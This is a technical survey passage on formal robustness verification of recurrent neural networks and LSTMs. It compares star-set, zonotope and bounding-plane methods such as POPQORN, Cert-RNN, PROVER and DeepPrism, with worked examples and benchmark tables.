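Tran and colleagues compute the set Hₜ of possible hidden states directly from the previous set Hₜ₋₁ and the new input set Xₜ:

```
Hₜ = ReLU( (W_h Hₜ₋₁ + b) ⊕ W_x Xₜ )
```

The verifier can compute the affine map W_h Hₜ₋₁ + b exactly for star sets. The symbol ⊕ denotes the Minkowski sum, the set of all sums of a point from one set and a point from the other. To compute it for two star sets, the verifier adds the centres, concatenates the two lists of basis vectors and keeps the constraints of both. It then handles the ReLU by either splitting the star or enclosing the uncertain neurons in triangles.

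The sum is exact because the attacker can choose xₜ freely, whatever the earlier inputs were, so every combination of an old state and a new input is possible.

A network with one hidden unit can serve as an example. Let hₜ = ReLU(0.5hₜ₋₁ + xₜ), with h₀ = 0, x₁ in [0.2, 0.6] and x₂ in [−0.4, 0]. The first input is 0.4 + 0.2α₁, where α₁ lies between −1 and 1. It is always positive, so h₁ = 0.4 + 0.2α₁. In the second step, the affine map gives 0.2 + 0.1α₁, and adding the new input −0.2 + 0.2α₂ gives

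```
z = 0.1α₁ + 0.2α₂,    between −0.3 and 0.3
```

z can be positive or negative, so the exact method produces two stars. One has the constraint 0.1α₁ + 0.2α₂ ≥ 0 and the state h₂ = z, and the other has the opposite constraint and the state h₂ = 0. Both constraints involve α₁ as well as α₂, so each star still shows which pairs of inputs lead to it. If a star at the last step overlaps the region of wrong decisions, the verifier can recover every input sequence that causes the error. The approximate method keeps one star and makes h₂ a new variable α₃ with α₃ ≥ 0, α₃ ≥ z and α₃ ≤ 0.5(z + 0.3).

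In a network with n hidden units, the first step can produce up to 2ⁿ stars, and the next step can split each of those into up to 2ⁿ. With an output layer of p ReLUs, the worst case after T steps is 2^(Tn+p) stars. For n = 4, T = 5 and p = 2, that is 2²², or 4,194,304. A sixth step would multiply this by 16. Each star can also gain one constraint each time a ReLU is applied, up to 22 in this example, in addition to those that describe the input boxes.

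The actual number of stars depends heavily on the input. Tran and colleagues ran the exact method on 25 inputs to a small speaker-recognition network. For ten of them, there was only one star after 20 steps, and the analysis took a few hundredths of a second. For the worst input, the count was 3 stars after five steps, 34 after ten, 377 after fifteen and 4,181 after twenty, and the time rose from 0.05 to 378 seconds. This growth is exponential, at a factor of about 1.6 per step, though slower than the doubling that a single hidden unit would cause if it split every star. At 20 steps, the exact method was on average about ten times faster than RNSVerify.

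The approximate method avoids this growth by keeping a single star. It spends most of its computing time finding the range of each neuron's input, which requires solving two linear programs per neuron. A quicker estimate uses only the upper and lower limits of each coefficient and ignores the constraints that link them. Tran and colleagues let the user set a relaxation factor between 0% and 100%. At 0%, the method solves the linear programs for every uncertain neuron, and at 100% it uses only estimates. In between, it solves them for the neurons with the largest triangles, where a loose range would add the most error.

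They compared this method with RnnVerify, a tool by Yuval Jacoby, Clark Barrett and Guy Katz that avoids unrolling by inferring invariants. Each of the six test networks had 40 inputs, one or two recurrent layers of two to eight units each, five ordinary layers of 32 ReLUs, and 20 outputs, one per speaker. Each sequence repeated the same input vector at every step, with ε = 0.01. The table gives the number of inputs, out of 25, proved robust and the average time for sequences of 20 steps.

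| Units in the recurrent layers | RnnVerify | Stars, 0% relaxation | Stars, 100% relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 in 5.0 s | 23 in 0.08 s | 23 in 0.05 s |
| 2 + 2 | 25 in 8.3 s | 9 in 92 s | 6 in 0.28 s |
| 4 | 12 in 151 s | 25 in 0.13 s | 24 in 0.05 s |
| 4 + 2 | 15 in 14 s | 18 in 14 s | 15 in 0.33 s |
| 4 + 4 | 8 in 2.6 s | 21 in 509 s | 12 in 0.43 s |
| 8 | 2 in 14 s | 17 in 11 s | 9 in 0.07 s |

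On the network with one layer of four units, the star method was more than a thousand times faster than RnnVerify and proved twice as many cases. On the network with two layers of four units each, it was almost 200 times slower unless the user relaxed it fully. Stacking recurrent layers seems to increase the running time more than adding units does. Eight units took 11 seconds in one layer and 509 seconds in two.

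Some of RnnVerify's proofs are wrong. For the small network, it reported all 25 inputs robust at every length up to 20, but the exact star method found counterexamples for 12 of them at length 20. RnnVerify still reported all 25 robust when Tran and colleagues raised ε to 1, a hundred times the original radius. Its high counts on the two smallest networks in the table therefore may not mean that it is more precise.

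### Bounding each step or the whole run

Working step by step does not in itself lose precision. In the example above, the set for h₂ still contains the coefficient α₁ of the first input, so it preserves the link between states and inputs. But the set gains variables and constraints at every step, much as an unrolled network gains layers. A verifier can keep the computation per step constant by replacing the state set with a simpler one, such as a box, before it continues, but this loses the connection to the earlier inputs.

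Suppose two entries of the state, a and b, both equal x₁ after the first step, with x₁ in [0, 1], and the second step computes ReLU(a − b). The true result is always 0. If the verifier passes only the box 0 ≤ a ≤ 1, 0 ≤ b ≤ 1 to the second step, it has to include the case a = 1, b = 0, so its upper bound on the result is 1. This error occurs even if the verifier analyses each step exactly, because the box passed between the steps doesn't include the constraint a = b.

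Chen, Preciado and Fazlyab (2022), in *One-Shot Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Dynamical Systems*, compared recursive and one-shot analysis for systems that apply the same network repeatedly to their own state. Recursive analysis bounds one step, then uses the resulting set as the input set for the next. One-shot analysis bounds the state at step t by running the verifier on all t steps together, starting from the original input set. The one-shot set can be looser, although one might expect it always to be tighter. They showed this with a ReLU network trained to imitate an oscillator with two state variables. When they bounded it with a method that carries linear bounds forward from layer to layer, the one-shot boxes over two steps were looser than the recursive ones.

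They then proved that one-shot analysis is never looser if the verifier is "separable", meaning that it encloses each layer with its own constraints and that the constraints of different layers share no auxiliary variables. The proof covers exact mixed-integer programs, linear programs that use the ReLU triangle, and linear bounds with back-substitution from the output to the input, but not the forward method in the counterexample.

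The proof compares the minimisation problems that the two analyses solve to find a lower bound on an output. One-shot analysis searches all assignments of values to the neurons that satisfy the constraints of every layer. Recursive analysis lets the later layers start from any state within the computed bounds, even one that the earlier layers cannot produce. It therefore searches a set that includes every one-shot assignment and usually others, so its minimum is equal or lower.

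The argument assumes that both analyses enclose each layer with the same constraints. A verifier for LSTMs usually chooses new lines and planes whenever its estimate of a neuron's range changes, and a plane chosen for a smaller region may be looser at some points. The theorem is therefore a good reason to prefer one-shot analysis for an LSTM, but it does not guarantee a tighter result for every way of choosing planes.

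Chen and colleagues compared recursive and one-shot analysis on a network with two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs that imitated a controlled cart-pole, a cart balancing a pole. Both analyses used linear programs with the triangle. The recursive boxes became too loose to be useful within eight steps, while the one-shot boxes remained informative for 30. Eight steps took the solver 161.3 seconds with one-shot analysis and 3.1 seconds with recursive analysis.

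One-shot analysis cannot make up for loose enclosures within the steps. A second cart-pole test included tanh units and a disturbance at every step, and it used back-substitution, which needs less computation than linear programming but gives looser bounds. The one-shot boxes were again tighter than the step-by-step boxes and took 2.22 seconds to compute instead of 1.01, but both became too loose after three steps. This test is more relevant to LSTMs than the first because LSTM activations are all curved.

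The analyst can also split the run into blocks of several steps and analyse each block as a whole. Chen and colleagues recommend making the blocks as large as time and memory allow. A run of 30 steps, for example, could be split into six blocks of five, with a simpler set passed from one block to the next. Passing a tighter set between blocks also helps. In the example with a and b, adding bounds on a − b to the box removes the error entirely. On the oscillator, describing each set with eight boundary lines instead of four narrowed the gap between the two analyses. For states with many entries, though, it is hard to know which combinations to bound.

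### When the output becomes the next input

The Minkowski sum is exact only if the new input is independent of the old state. In a control system, the input usually depends on the old state, because the controller's action changes the next measurement it receives. Zhang and Xu handle this case by using one recurrent ReLU network as the controller and another as a model of the machine. The combined network's output at one step is its input at the next.

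Adding the old state set to the new input set would combine a state from one run with an input from another. An operation called the constrained product prevents this. Each set is a hybrid zonotope, and the equations of the later set include those that define the earlier one. The constrained product lists these shared equations once and uses the same coefficients for both parts, so each pair it contains comes from a single initial state. The result lies inside the Cartesian product, which contains all pairs, whether or not they can occur together.

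The same operation gives a state-pair set, which contains every pair (x₁, xₜ) of an initial state and the state it leads to at step t. To obtain the forward reachable set, the verifier restricts x₁ to the chosen initial set and keeps only xₜ. To obtain the backward reachable set, it restricts xₜ to a target region and keeps only x₁, which gives every initial state that leads into that region. Both sets are exact. If a safety proof fails, the backward set shows which initial states caused the failure.

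Each ReLU of uncertain sign adds four continuous coefficients, one two-valued coefficient and three equations to the state-pair set. Zhang and Xu demonstrated the method on two carts linked by springs and dampers, with four recurrent units for the carts and eight for the controller. The number of uncertain ReLUs was 3 at the second step and 9 at the fifth. With a four-dimensional box as the starting set, the fifth state-pair set therefore has 40 continuous coefficients, 9 two-valued ones and 27 equations, and can have up to 512 pieces.

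To limit this growth, the user can set a maximum number of two-valued coefficients. The method ranks the uncertain ReLUs of all layers and steps together by the area of their triangles. It represents those with the largest triangles exactly, up to the limit, and encloses the rest. In the cart example, a limit of 9 gives the exact sets, and a limit of 2 gives larger sets that contain them. Raising the limit never makes the set larger. Zhang and Xu report the sizes of their sets but no running times, and 12 recurrent units over five steps is a small test. Checking safety also requires solving one mixed-integer program per step, so the exponential computation time may reappear there.

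### Keeping h and c together in an LSTM

An LSTM can be unrolled in the same way, with each copy of the cell passing both h and c to the next. But the LSTM's curved functions and gate products rule out RNSVerify's exact translation and the exact star method. Approximate methods still work if they track two relations that a simple ReLU network does not have.

The first is the relation between h and c. Since hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ) and the output gate is positive, each entry of h has the same sign as the corresponding entry of c. For example, if an LSTM has one state entry, c lies in [−1, 1] and the output gate is 0.5, then h = 0.5·tanh(c) lies between −0.381 and 0.381. If the next forget gate is σ(4h), it lies between 0.179 and 0.821.

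With separate sets for h and c, the verifier has to allow the largest forget gate value together with c = −1, so it bounds the product of the gate and the old cell state by [−0.821, 0.821]. In the network, a negative c always comes with a forget gate value below 0.5, and the true range is [−0.179, 0.821]. The separate sets therefore make the range 64% wider in a single step. A joint set of pairs (h, c) can avoid much of this widening. For example, a star set can enclose the curve h = 0.5·tanh(c) between two straight lines, which excludes most of the impossible pairs, although it cannot represent the curve exactly.

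The other relation is among the three gates and the candidate, which all depend on hₜ₋₁ and xₜ. If xₜ is independent of the past, the Minkowski sum of the contributions from hₜ₋₁ and xₜ is exact for any one of them. Computing four such sums and treating the results as independent is still sound, but it is loose because it can include combinations of values that cannot occur together.

Suppose the forget gate's input is h + x and the input gate's is h − x, with h and x both in [−0.1, 0.1]. Each gate input ranges over [−0.2, 0.2], so bounding them separately allows every pair in a square of area 0.16. The pairs that can occur form a diamond of area 0.08. The two gate inputs cannot both be 0.2, because the first would need x = 0.1 and the second x = −0.1.

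The verifier can preserve the dependence between the gates by adding the coefficients of xₜ once per step and computing all four gate inputs with a single affine map. For an LSTM with 32 state entries and ten inputs, it starts from a joint set for h, c and x with 74 dimensions. The map turns this into 128 gate inputs and passes the 32 old cell values along unchanged. All 160 quantities then depend on the same coefficients, and so do the products that the verifier encloses next.

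Zhang and Xu's constrained product would preserve the relation between two quantities in hybrid zonotopes, because it ties both to their shared inputs. Linear bounds with back-substitution also preserve much of this relation, because they insert the worst-case inputs only at the end.

A joint set also grows faster than in a ReLU network. With one new coefficient per gate product, a star set for this LSTM gains 96 coefficients at nearly every step, plus ten for the new input. If this requires too much computation and the analyst has to simplify the set between blocks of steps, a plain box would discard the relation between h and c. Bounding a few combinations of each entry of h with the corresponding entry of c would preserve part of that relation with a moderate amount of computation.

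A designer who can still choose the model can pick one that carries no state, such as a convolutional network. In *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis*, Pal, Manzanas Lopez and Johnson (2023) applied star sets to convolutional networks that estimate the charge of a battery or the remaining life of a jet engine from past measurements. These networks accept sequences of any length, and the tests used 30 steps. With 1% noise on all five battery measurements, the analysis proved that the charge estimate stayed within 5% of the true value at all 100 points tested, but with 2.5% noise it could not prove this at any of them.

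Long inputs also require a lot of computation for these networks. Analysing 1% noise took 0.8 seconds when only the last step was noisy and 36 seconds when all 30 steps were. For the engine, which had 17 measurements, Pal and colleagues left out the case of noise in every measurement at every step because it needed too much computation. A proof about a convolutional network also gives no guarantee for an LSTM trained on the same data.

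## Bounding the gate products with planes

Back-substitution needs a linear function above and a linear function below every nonlinear operation in the network. The graph of a gate product is a surface, so the verifier encloses it between two planes. For σ(x)·tanh(y), with x between l_x and u_x and y between l_y and u_y, it needs coefficients that satisfy

```
A_L·x + B_L·y + C_L  ≤  σ(x)·tanh(y)  ≤  A_U·x + B_U·y + C_U
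```

at every point of that rectangle. Such planes always exist, because horizontal planes at the smallest and largest values of the product satisfy the condition. Horizontal planes give no better result than interval arithmetic, though, since they ignore how the product depends on x and y. Tilted planes keep part of that dependence, and the verifiers in this section differ mainly in how they choose the tilt.

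### From planes to a bound on the scores

The verifier processes time steps in order. It first finds the range of every gate input, which determines the rectangles for the products fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ and iₜ ⊙ gₜ. It then bounds each product between two planes and adds the planes to get linear bounds on the new cell state cₜ. The range of cₜ determines the rectangle for the last product, oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ), which gives the hidden state.

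To bound the difference between two class scores from below, the verifier starts at the last step, where the difference is a weighted sum of the entries of h_T. Back-substitution replaces each entry with one of its two planes, giving a linear expression in the output gate's inputs and the cell state c_T. Replacing c_T with its planes leaves only x_T, h_{T−1} and c_{T−1}, because every gate input is an affine function of x_T and h_{T−1}. The verifier repeats this for each earlier step until only the input sequence remains. The minimum of the final expression over the input boxes is its value at the original sequence minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients.

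An LSTM with 32 state entries has 96 gate products per step, and bounding them takes up to 192 planes. The analysis also needs the ranges of 128 gate inputs and 32 cell values at each step. Computing each range requires a separate back-substitution through all the earlier steps, so the total work grows roughly with the square of the sequence length.

### Searching for each plane

In *POPQORN*, Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019) worked out how to bound gate products with planes and gave the first robustness guarantees for LSTMs. The best plane around a gate product has no simple formula, so they treated finding each plane as a separate optimization problem. Their tool, also called POPQORN, adjusts the plane's coefficients by gradient descent, which improves a solution in many small steps.

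The tool reports a certified radius, the largest ε for which it can complete a proof. It finds this by binary search, raising ε after each success and lowering it after each failure. Ko and colleagues compared the certified radius with the size of the disturbance an attack needed to change the network's answer. The table gives the averages of both for 32-unit LSTMs that read images of handwritten digits from MNIST, with every frame disturbed.

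| Frames per image | Certified radius | Radius of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0202 | 0.2546 |
| 7 | 0.0165 | 0.2635 |
| 14 | 0.0099 | 0.3148 |

The smallest radius that can change an answer lies between the certified radius and the size of the disturbance found by the attack. Going from 4 frames to 14 halves the certified radius, but the attack needs a slightly larger disturbance. The longer networks therefore do not seem more vulnerable, and looser bounds probably explain most of the decline. However, the attack may work less well on long sequences, so the comparison is not conclusive.

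The search is slow. On a server with 16 graphics processors, Ko and colleagues needed about four hours for 1,000 images of 4 frames and a day for the same number of 14 frames. That is roughly 4 and 23 minutes of processor time per image, respectively.

Ko and colleagues also used the tool to find which parts of an input matter most, by disturbing one frame and keeping the others fixed. For an LSTM that sorts questions by the kind of answer they ask for, "name" was among the three words with the smallest certified radius in a question about an entity. For digits recorded as pen strokes, points late in the sequence had larger radii than early ones. Ko and colleagues explain that late points influence the digit's overall shape less. Ryou and colleagues saw the same pattern with slices of images, but attribute it to the verifier, because an error at the first frame passes through every later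 step. Both effects may be present, so a small certified radius alone does not show that the network is sensitive to a frame.

### Formulas for each case

Du, Ji and colleagues replaced the search with formulas in *Cert-RNN* (2021). Their tool makes the upper and lower planes parallel, so they share the coefficients A and B and differ only in the constant. It can then carry the product forward as a zonotope. The plane midway between the two becomes the new expression, and one new coefficient covers the gap.

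The best formula depends on the signs of the inputs. The range of each of the two inputs can be positive, negative or contain zero, which gives nine cases for σ(x)·tanh(y), several of them mirror images of others. For σ(x)·y only the range of y matters, which gives three cases. When both inputs of σ(x)·tanh(y) are positive, the slopes are

```
A = (σ(u_x) − σ(l_x))·(tanh(u_y) + tanh(l_y)) / (2(u_x − l_x))
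B = (σ(u_x) + σ(l_x))·(tanh(u_y) − tanh(l_y)) / (2(u_y − l_y))
```

A is the average slope of the surface along the two edges of the rectangle parallel to the x axis, and B is the same for the y axis. The lower plane passes through two opposite corners of the surface, and the upper plane touches the surface at a single point. For example, if both inputs range over [0.4, 1.6], then A = 0.127, B = 0.323, and the product is always within 0.063 of 0.127x + 0.323y + 0.048.

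Du and colleagues also tested a simpler version that encloses the sigmoid, the tanh and their multiplication separately. That version adds three error terms per product, compared with one in Cert-RNN. The table compares the certified radius and running time for 32-unit LSTMs that read handwritten digits, when the attacker can disturb one frame.

| Frames | POPQORN | Separate enclosures | Cert-RNN |
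|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0152 in 47 min | 0.0132 in 0.9 min | 0.0187 in 2.7 min |
| 4 | 0.0093 in 552 min | 0.0071 in 7.6 min | 0.0095 in 29 min |
| 7 | 0.0054 in 1,523 min | 0.0031 in 21 min | 0.0056 in 91 min |

Enclosing the product as a single function increases the radius by 42% at one frame, 34% at four and 81% at seven. Cert-RNN's radius is 23% larger than POPQORN's at one frame, but only 2% larger at four and 4% larger at seven. Cert-RNN is still at least 16 times faster, so on longer sequences its formulas save a lot of time but tighten the bounds only slightly.

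The analysis remained slow on text. On an LSTM that reads movie reviews of about 22 words, Cert-RNN took about 41 hours. POPQORN needed more than 24 hours for a single word.

### Sampling followed by an exact correction

Ryou and colleagues took another route with their tool PROVER. They define the best lower plane as the one that leaves the smallest volume between itself and the surface. Finding it exactly is difficult because the plane has to stay below the surface at infinitely many points. PROVER therefore picks 100 random points (xᵢ, yᵢ) in the rectangle and solves an easier problem:

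```
minimise    Σ [ σ(xᵢ)·tanh(yᵢ) − (A·xᵢ + B·yᵢ + C) ]
subject to  A·xᵢ + B·yᵢ + C ≤ σ(xᵢ)·tanh(yᵢ)   for every i
```

Each σ(xᵢ)·tanh(yᵢ) is a fixed number, so this is a linear program with only three unknowns, A, B and C, that a solver finishes quickly. As the number of points increases, the volume approaches the smallest possible value with high probability.

The resulting plane may be unsound, because it can rise above the surface between the sampled points. PROVER corrects this by computing the smallest gap between surface and plane over the whole rectangle:

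```
F(x, y) = σ(x)·tanh(y) − (A·x + B·y + C)
Δ = minimum of F over the rectangle
```

It then adds Δ to C. For example, if the plane's greatest height above the surface is 0.006, Δ is −0.006, and adding it lowers the whole plane by 0.006. The plane then touches the surface at one or more points and lies below it everywhere else.

The correction restores soundness only if Δ is exact, and another round of sampling could miss the minimum. PROVER finds it with calculus. At a minimum inside the rectangle, both partial derivatives of F must be zero:

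```
∂F/∂x = σ(x)(1 − σ(x))·tanh(y) − A = 0
∂F/∂y = σ(x)(1 − tanh²(y)) − B = 0
```

On an edge, where one variable is fixed, only the derivative along the edge has to be zero. With s = σ(x) and t = tanh(y), this leaves three equations to solve:

| Possible position of the minimum | Equation |
|---|---|
| On an edge with x fixed, where σ(x) = S | 1 − t² = B/S |
| On an edge with y fixed, where tanh(y) = T | s(1 − s) = A/T |
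| Inside the rectangle | s⁴ − (2 + B)s³ + (1 + 2B)s² − Bs − A² = 0 |

Solving the second of the derivative conditions for t² and substituting the result into the first gives the last equation, which has at most four solutions. Including the candidates on the edges and the four corners, there are at most 16 points to check, and Δ is the smallest value of F at these points. The same calculation with a maximum instead of a minimum corrects the upper plane.

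The product σ(x)·y, which carries the old cell state forward, is easier because its gap from a plane never has a minimum or maximum inside the rectangle. Let G(x, y) = σ(x)·y − (Ax + By + C). Its second derivatives are

```
∂²G/∂x²  = σ(x)(1 − σ(x))(1 − 2σ(x))·y
∂²G/∂y²  = 0
∂²G/∂x∂y = σ(x)(1 − σ(x))
```

At an interior minimum or maximum, the product of G's second derivatives in x and in y cannot be smaller than the square of its mixed derivative. Here the product is 0 and the square is always positive, so any interior point where both slopes are zero is a saddle, where G rises in some directions and falls in others. On an edge with x fixed, G is a straight line in y, so its extremes are at the corners. PROVER therefore only has to solve s(1 − s) = A/y on the two edges with y fixed and compare at most eight points.

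### A two-unit cell

Ryou and colleagues illustrate the method with a single LSTM step that has one input, x, between −1.2 and 1.2, and two hidden units. There is no earlier state, so the forget gate plays no part. In the first unit, both gates and the candidate receive x. In the second, they all receive u = 0.5x + 1, which lies between 0.4 and 1.6. The cell therefore computes

```
c1 = σ(x)·tanh(x)      h1 = σ(x)·tanh(c1)
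c2 = σ(u)·tanh(u)      h2 = σ(u)·tanh(c2)
```

The correct class has score h2, so the task is to prove that the margin h2 − h1 is positive for every x. The true minimum of the margin is about 0.10, at x = 1.2.

Interval arithmetic gives c1 the range [−0.64, 0.64] and h1 the range [−0.43, 0.43]. It gives c2 the range [0.23, 0.77] and h2 the range [0.13, 0.54]. The smallest h2 minus the largest h1 gives a lower bound of about −0.30 on the margin h2 − h1. Because this bound is negative, it doesn't prove that h2 is always larger than h1.

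The verifier needs the range of c2 to place planes around h2. The paper gives this range as [−0.79, 0.62], but recomputing it gives about [0.23, 0.77]. Since u is always positive, both factors of c2 are positive, and as u increases, σ(u) rises from 0.599 to 0.832 and tanh(u) from 0.380 to 0.922. The printed range therefore includes negative values that the cell cannot produce and omits 0.77, which c2 reaches at x = 1.2.

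The paper's lower plane for h2, 0.04u + 0.46c2 + 0.01, agrees with the recomputed range. The table compares this plane with the surface at the corners of the rectangle.

| u | c2 | Surface σ(u)·tanh(c2) | Plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2275 | 0.134 | 0.131 |
| 1.6 | 0.2275 | 0.186 | 0.179 |
| 0.4 | 0.7668 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| 1.6 | 0.7668 | 0.537 | 0.427 |

The surface curves downwards along both axes over this rectangle, so a plane below it at all four corners is below it everywhere in the rectangle. The plane would be unsound over the printed range, because at u = 0.4 and c2 = −0.79 its height is −0.34, which is above the surface at −0.39. PROVER's correction would have lowered the plane.

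The proof attempt uses four of the paper's planes:

```
h2 ≥  0.04u + 0.46c2 + 0.01        c2 ≥  0.07u + 0.27u + 0.09
h1 ≤ −0.09x + 0.66c1 + 0.14        c1 ≤ −0.04x + 0.38x + 0.25
```

The two planes for c2 and c1 simplify to 0.34u + 0.09 and 0.34x + 0.25, because the gate and the candidate have the same input. Substituting them into the planes for h2 and h1, and then replacing u with 0.5x + 1, gives

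```
h2 − h1 ≥ 0.196u − 0.134x − 0.254
        = −0.036x − 0.057
```

The smallest value is about −0.10, at x = 1.2. Ryou and colleagues report −0.11, and the difference is due to rounding in the printed coefficients. (One line of their derivation has −0.10 as a constant where these coefficients give −0.25, but the final bound is consistent with −0.25.)

The planes close almost half of the gap between the interval bound and the true minimum, but the verifier still returns "unknown". Most of the remaining error comes from h2. At x = 1.2 the planes guarantee only h2 ≥ 0.37, although the true value is 0.54. For h1 they give at most 0.47, close to the true 0.43. The lower plane for h2 almost touches the surface at three corners of its rectangle, but x = 1.2 puts the cell at the fourth corner, where the plane is 0.11 too low. The plane that leaves the smallest volume between itself and the surface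 is not always the most useful for a given proof, and PROVER can also learn a combination of several planes for each property.

### What PROVER could prove

Ryou and colleagues compared PROVER with POPQORN on an LSTM with 32 units that read each image in seven frames. They used only ten images because POPQORN was so slow. With the attacker limited to one frame at a time, PROVER certified larger radii than POPQORN at every frame. For the first frame, which passes through all seven steps, PROVER took an average of 65 seconds per image with single planes and 348 seconds with learned combinations, while POPQORN took 2,160 seconds.

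They then let the attacker disturb every frame by up to 0.01 and tried to certify 100 correctly classified images. With single planes, the certified share was 89% when the network read each image in four frames and 56% when it used seven. Learned combinations raised these shares only to 91% and 63%. With single planes and four frames, adding LSTM layers lowered the share from 89% with one layer to 73% with two and 65% with three, while widening the single layer from 32 to 128 units raised it to 95%. Precision therefore seems to depend less on the size of each step than on the number of gate products an error passes through.

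Ryou and colleagues also tested PROVER on a much larger network, with four LSTM layers of 256 units each, that recognises six kinds of human activity from motion sensor data. It ran faster there than on the speech networks, which they attribute to the small number of classes, since the verifier has to repeat the back-substitution for every incorrect class.

### Planes cannot help if the input set is already loose

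Before an LSTM reads speech, a program usually cuts the recording into short frames, measures the strength of each frequency, groups the frequencies into bands and takes logarithms. An attacker changes the original recording, so a proof has to cover these steps as well.

Most of this processing is linear, including the Fourier transform that separates the frequencies, and back-substitution handles the linear steps exactly. The squares and logarithms are not linear, so PROVER bounds each between two lines. For x², the upper line joins the two end points of the curve, and the lower line is normally parallel to it and touches the curve in the middle.

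This lower line can fall below zero even though the square never does, and the next nonlinear step, a logarithm, is undefined for negative numbers. If x ranges over [0.1, 0.5], for example, the line is 0.6x − 0.09, which equals −0.03 at x = 0.1. PROVER then chooses a less steep line that touches the curve near x = 0.2 and stays just above zero at x = 0.1. The new line is looser over most of the range but keeps the logarithm defined.

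The test used recordings of spoken digits from the Free Spoken Digit Dataset. A network with two LSTM layers of 32 units classified them from about 15 frames each, with 83.6% accuracy. At −90 dB, where the disturbance's peak is about 1/31,600 of the signal's, PROVER with single planes certified 86% of the recordings. When Ryou and colleagues replaced the linear bounds on the squares and logarithms with intervals, the share dropped to 61%. At −80 dB, it dropped from 70% to 20%.

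Both versions built the planes inside the LSTM in the same way, so the whole loss came from the preprocessing. Intervals lose the information that many of the network's inputs depend on the same sound samples, and no later choice of planes can recover it. The disturbances in these proofs are also far quieter than ordinary background noise. At −90 dB, they are about as large as one step of a 16-bit recording at full volume.

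### Volume and surface area

PROVER solves one linear program for the upper plane and another for the lower, which Lin and colleagues think ignores how the two planes relate to each other. Their tool DeepPrism instead fits both planes in one program. The planes and the vertical walls through the rectangle's four sides enclose a box with a slanted top and bottom, and DeepPrism tries to make this box small.

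Its volume has a simple formula. If z_U and z_L are the heights of the upper and lower planes at the centre of the rectangle, then

```
volume = (u_x − l_x)·(u_y − l_y)·(z_U − z_L)
```

The area of the rectangle is fixed, so minimising the volume means bringing the planes as close together as possible at the centre. PROVER's sum depends on where the sampled points fall, whereas the formula does not involve them. With 100 random points, their average position is typically about 3% of the rectangle's width from the centre.

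Apart from that sampling error, the two tools minimise the same quantity. The volume between the surface and a lower plane is smallest when the plane is as high as possible at the centre, which is also the optimum under DeepPrism's formula. Solving for both planes together gives the same planes as solving for each separately, because the volume is a term for the upper plane minus a term for the lower, and no constraint involves both planes. The joint program does save one call to the solver.

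The main change is a second term for surface area. Volume alone often doesn't determine a single plane, as the lower plane for h2 in the two-unit cell shows. The centre of its rectangle lies halfway between the corners (1.6, 0.2275) and (0.4, 0.7668). A plane that touches the surface at both corners can tilt about the line through them without changing its height at the centre (0.286), so the volume stays the same. DeepPrism chooses the flatter of two such planes because it gives the solid a smaller surface area.

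The exact surface area contains square roots, which a linear program cannot handle. Lin and colleagues replace it with the sum of the differences in height between each plane's centre and its corners, and prove that the area tends to increase with this sum. The program then minimises

```
α·(z_U − z_L) + (1 − α)·(sum of the height differences)
```

A search over α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001 selected 0.674, which gave the largest average margin between the correct class and the others.

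For a single plane, the sum equals twice its larger rise across the rectangle, so the second term always favours flat planes, even when they increase the volume. This makes the bound worse in the two-unit cell. With α = 0.674, the formula lowers the centre of the plane for h2 from 0.286 to 0.186. At x = 1.2, the point that determines whether the proof succeeds, the plane's height is only 0.24, whereas every plane with the smallest volume reaches at least 0.44. The formula alone therefore gives little reason to expect tighter bounds, and the case for DeepPrism depends on its test results.

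The tests used four datasets. The table shows the percentage of 100 sampled inputs that each method certified. PROVER and DeepPrism used one upper and one lower plane per product. The table also includes RNN-Guard, a zonotope method that Zhang, Du and colleagues (2023) designed for attacks on several frames at once.

| Test | RNN-Guard | PROVER | DeepPrism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 frames, 32 units, ε = 0.012 | 40 | 45 | 83 |
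| MNIST, 4 frames, 128 units, ε = 0.012 | 62 | 86 | 93 |
| MNIST, 7 frames, 32 units, ε = 0.012 | 7 | 14 | 53 |
| Google Speech Commands, −100 dB | 20 | 44 | 46 |
| Free Spoken Digit Dataset, −90 dB | 27 | 86 | 88 |
| Movie reviews, ε = 0.05 | 51 | 77 | 84 |

The gain depends heavily on the task. On MNIST, DeepPrism certified 38 more images than PROVER for the smallest network but only 7 more for the widest. On the two speech datasets, the difference was two recordings out of 100, which could easily be chance. The difference on speech may be small because much of the precision is lost in the squares and logarithms, where the new planes have no effect.

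For movie reviews, the attacker changes the numbers that represent each word, so the result does not cover replacing one word with another. DeepPrism's lead on the reviews was 7 points at ε = 0.05 and 11 at 0.07, but only 1 at 0.09, where it certified 28% of them.

DeepPrism and PROVER had similar running times. On the first MNIST network, DeepPrism took 1.79 seconds and PROVER took 1.47. On Google Speech Commands at −100 dB, DeepPrism took 15 seconds and PROVER took 18.

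## Tightening bounds that fail to prove the property

When a verifier returns "unknown", it makes sense to search for a counterexample first, because tighter bounds can't prove a false property. If the search finds none, the verifier can use more computation to tighten the bounds. It can choose bounding planes that help prove the property rather than planes that lie close to the surface, or it can split the problem into smaller cases and prove the property for each one.

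### Learning which planes to use

The proof for the two-unit cell failed because the lower plane for h2 was 0.11 too low at x = 1.2, the input that determines the outcome. A different plane fits much better there but is looser elsewhere. PROVER therefore computes several planes for each bound and learns how to mix them.

Ryou and colleagues cut the rectangle along each of its diagonals, which gives four overlapping triangles. They fit one plane to points sampled from each triangle and one to points from the whole rectangle, so each bound has five candidates. A candidate fitted to a triangle must still stay on the correct side of the surface over the whole rectangle. For h2, the five lower candidates include only two different planes:

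```
flat:    h2 ≥ 0.04u + 0.46c2 + 0.01
steep:   h2 ≥ 0.13u + 0.63c2 − 0.17
```

At the corner that caused the failure, the surface is at 0.537, the steep plane at 0.521 and the flat plane at 0.427. At the opposite corner, the surface is at 0.134, the steep plane at only 0.025 and the flat plane at 0.131.

A weighted average of sound planes is also sound. If L₁ and L₂ are both at most f at every point of the rectangle, and the weights λ₁ and λ₂ are non-negative and add up to 1, then

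```
λ₁·L₁ + λ₂·L₂  ≤  λ₁·f + λ₂·f  =  f
```

The weights must not be negative. Weights of 2 for the flat plane and −1 for the steep one also add up to 1, but the combined plane then has a height of 0.236 at the corner where the surface is at 0.134. PROVER prevents negative weights with the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1.

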